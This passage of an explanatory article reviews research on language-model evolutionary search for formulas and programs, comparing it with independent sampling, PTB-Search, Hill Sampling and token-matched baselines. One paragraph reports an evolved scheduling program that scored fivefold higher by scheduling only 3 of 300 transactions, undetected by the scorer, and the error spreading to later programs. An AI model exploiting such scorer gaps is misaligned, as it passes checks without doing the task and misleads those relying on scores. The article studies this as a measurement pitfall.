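| Selected parents in the prompt | 0.045 | 16 |
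| Instructions to combine parents | 0.200 | 11 |
| Selecting sets of terms | 0.000000005 | 50 |

Showing selected parents to the model made no clear difference, and asking it to recombine them made the results worse. Almost all the recombined formulas (98.7%) were valid, so malformed output was not the reason. Li also traced individual terms from parents to offspring and found that useful ones were only weakly heritable, which, as in breeding, limits how much choosing better parents can help.

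The quality of a run's first independent proposals predicted whether it would succeed, with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.959. This means there was a 95.9% probability that a randomly chosen successful run had better first proposals than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

The tie with independent sampling at an equal budget is much stronger evidence than the AUC that later rounds are useless. First proposals would predict success even if evolution improved every run, because easy problems tend to have both good first proposals and good final formulas.

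### Selecting sets of terms

Li's alternative, PTB-Search, takes recombination away from the language model. It collects 100 independent formulas, splits them into the terms that they add together, and pools these in a dictionary with some generic mathematical terms. An ordinary program then looks for the set of up to six terms that best explains the training data in a formula of the form

prediction = β₀ + β₁ × term₁ + … + β₆ × term₆

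For each set of terms, least squares finds the coefficients β that minimise the squared error. In one problem the dictionary held 74 terms, which allow about 185 million sets of six. The program cannot try them all, so it builds sets up gradually and keeps only the most promising. The winning formula combined three terms from the model's proposals with two generic ones, and no single proposal had contained the whole set.

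Scoring whole sets matters because a term's value depends on the other terms in the set. If the true formula is the difference between two terms that rise together, neither may predict the result well alone, but together they predict it exactly. In a larger test of 717 runs with Llama-3.1-8B, two methods that rated terms individually solved 74 and 78 runs, while the best method that rated sets solved 169. All three chose from the same dictionaries.

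When the search could use terms from only one proposal, it solved 17 of the 75 runs in the main comparison, about as many as independent sampling. So most of the improvement depended on combining material from several proposals, as maize breeders combined alleles from different founders. This combining did not require further generations. Over later generations, the number of solved runs in one version fell from 50 to 47, then rose to 51 and stayed there for three generations. In a cruder version, it fell from 50 to 38.

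On the benchmark's official set of 239 problems, PTB-Search with Llama-3.1-8B reached 73.2% accuracy with 100 model calls per problem. The best published method with the same model reached 49.2% with 1,000 calls. But the language model accounts for only part of PTB-Search's performance. Generic terms alone, with no model proposals, solved 35 of the 75 runs in the main comparison. In the Llama test, they solved 160 of 717, while the basic version of PTB-Search, which uses both generic and model-proposed terms, solved 135. PTB-Search did have a lower median error in both tests.

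### Where building on earlier programs helps

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) provides some of the strongest evidence that iteration can help. Its method shows a model the best program so far, asks for hundreds of independent edits, and replaces the program whenever an edit scores at least as well. The paper compares this with repeatedly editing the original program, using the same model and number of attempts.

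In one task, programs had to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. Only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top scores. The best packing took 14 rounds of 512 edits and slightly beat AlphaEvolve's. On Paul Erdős's problem about overlapping functions, Hill Sampling also found the best single result, but repeated sampling did well on average. On a problem about sets of whole numbers, the methods did not differ significantly. Beck and colleagues suspect that the starting program was a poor guide for the model there, because the program searched only numbers below 250, whereas the best known sets contain numbers up to the millions.

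They also tested many of the features that evolutionary systems add, including several parents in one prompt, separate subpopulations and deliberately varied parents. None significantly improved on showing the model the single best program. Updating the model's weights during the search raised the average score on circle packing but lowered the best score.

*CodeEvolve* (2025), by contrast, finds that the extra machinery helps. Its ablations, which remove parts of a system to see what each contributes, compare the full system with simpler evolution and with repeated use of the initial prompt. For 26 circles, simpler evolution needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system. For 32 circles, only the full system of these three beat AlphaEvolve. Versions that showed the model two or three other solutions as inspiration could also beat AlphaEvolve, but versions that only refined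 one line of programs did not.

Li found a similar exception when a language model wrote programs for packing items into as few bins as possible, each program being a rule for choosing a bin. On easy instances, no evolutionary method was significantly better than independent sampling. On hard ones, independent sampling used 3.91% more bins than necessary. Showing the model selected parents reduced this to 3.57%, which was not a significant improvement. A method that kept a separate population of programs and recombined them reached 3.36%. Instructing the model to combine two parents gave the best result, 3.20%, with a quarter of the budget. These results come from only nine comparisons per method, after Li excluded some runs because of billing and connection errors.

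### What each proposal costs

Two search methods that make the same number of proposals can use different numbers of tokens. A prompt that contains earlier programs is longer than one that only describes the task, and some systems make additional calls to guide the search. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks. On average, one evolved proposal used 5.7 times as many tokens as one independent sample. If improvements are rare, showing the model a parent program is therefore worth the extra tokens only if it makes each proposal at least 5.7 times as likely to be an improvement.

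The table shows how much higher the best evolved score was than the best score from independent samples when Oved and colleagues gave both approaches the same number of tokens. Each range covers the three evolutionary methods, and a dash means they did not test the combination.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 23% to 28% | 17% to 26% | – |
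| Circle packing | 1% to 4% | 1% to 7% | – |
| Planning data transfers | −1% to 5% | – | 53% to 59% |
| Scheduling transactions | 2% to 4% | – | 15% to 25% |
| Scheduling a model server | 0% | – | 6% to 15% |

The Heilbronn problem is to arrange points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues at first attributed the differences to the tasks, because evolution had an advantage on Heilbronn with two different models. With Gemini, its advantage on the task of planning data transfers rose from almost nothing to more than 50%, which shows that the model matters too.

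Small percentages can also understate what evolution achieved. On circle packing, the final doubling of the number of independent samples improved their best score by 0.00%, so further sampling was unlikely to close a 4% gap. AlphaEvolve's record on that task beat the previous best by only 0.07%. The comparison ended while evolution was still making progress, because Oved and colleagues had run out of independent samples to compare it with.

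Checking the winning programs mattered more than correcting for tokens. With GPT-5 mini, the token correction reduced evolution's average advantage from 9% to 7%. Before the check, one evolved program for scheduling transactions had scored five times as high as the best independent sample. It had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, an error the scorer did not detect. After Oved and colleagues removed such programs, the fivefold advantage shrank to 2%. Only 3 of the 120 runs on that task had ended with an incomplete schedule as their best program. But if 2.5% of runs end with an error that outscores every valid program, the best of 40 runs has a 64% chance of being such an error. Within a run, the error also spreads through the prompts. In the worst case, the 69 highest-scoring programs all contained the same error.

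*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. Independent sampling did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve, a more elaborate evolutionary system, on four of the nine, and a simple loop that showed the model randomly chosen earlier programs did so on six. The comparison used only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck could have changed some of these results. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, independent sampling came within about 0.15% of AlphaEvolve's circle-packing result.

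Changing the search space had a larger effect than changing the search method. On a problem in Fourier analysis, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all three methods improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a broader class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482, a further improvement roughly 20 times as large. The earlier version excluded those functions, so selection could not have found them.

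### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is how well the score tracks progress. Li's formulas were scored by their error on the training data, which was finely graded but a poor guide to the goal. In one problem, many sets of terms fitted the training data almost equally well, but their errors on new data differed by a factor of about 100,000. A model can therefore keep improving the training score while the error on new data stays the same or rises. In the Heilbronn problem, every increase in the area of the smallest triangle is progress, and Oved and colleagues note that editing a good program keeps producing improvements for a long time.

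A score can also be too coarse. The number of multiplications in a matrix algorithm is a whole number, so a program that reaches 49 more reliably than its parent would score no better on that count alone. Novikov and colleagues also scored each program by the share of random starting points from which it reached its best result. This rewarded intermediate improvements, as partial credit did in the sorting-robot puzzles.

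Whether ordinary software or a language model should combine the variants depends partly on how easily their parts fit together. The terms of a formula are simply added, so ordinary software can test sets of them and adjust all the coefficients at once. A piece of one program often makes no sense in another until something rewrites the code around it, which a language model can do. This would fit Li's finding that recombination by prompting hurt with formulas and helped with hard bin packing. But putting several parents in one prompt did not help Beck and colleagues' programs on the Erdős problem, so the evidence is mixed even for code.

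Short searches may also miss advantages that take many rounds to appear. Suppose a solution needs 15 successive improvements, as the matrix program did, and each takes 20 proposals on average. The whole sequence would take about 300 proposals, so a budget of 100, as in Li's formula test, would produce only about 5 of the improvements. Longer runs are not always better, however. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) found that the best use of a small budget on the model-server task was 4 runs of 196 rounds with one evolutionary method but 36 runs of 22 rounds with another.

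Most lines of descent are short in practice. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of 100 rounds each. The typical winning program was only six steps from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on programming contests. Much of the later progress on mathematical tasks could have come from adjusting numbers. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and tuned their numerical constants with a standard optimisation method. With 24 evaluations each, 13 of 15 programs matched or beat the final result of the run they came from.

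The model may also make poor use of the parents it sees. In the same runs, about 30% of the lines of code that models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. When Pelleriti and colleagues reused the exact prompts that had produced 36 record-breaking programs, the new programs typically reached only 76% of the original score, so each record depended partly on a lucky draw from the model.

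Showing the model a working program may help even if the program was not selected for its score. On the Heilbronn problem, Gideoni and colleagues' loop chose parent programs at random and still matched AlphaEvolve's score of 0.0365, while independent sampling reached 0.0334.

A developer can measure the value of selection the way breeders measure realised heritability. Half of the prompts would contain high-scoring parent programs and the other half average ones, with everything else the same. The difference in average score between the two groups of offspring, divided by the difference between their parents, gives the share of the parents' advantage that carries over. If this share is close to zero, choosing better parents barely helps the search, and the tokens used to show parents would be more useful for generating independent samples, unless seeing any working program helps.
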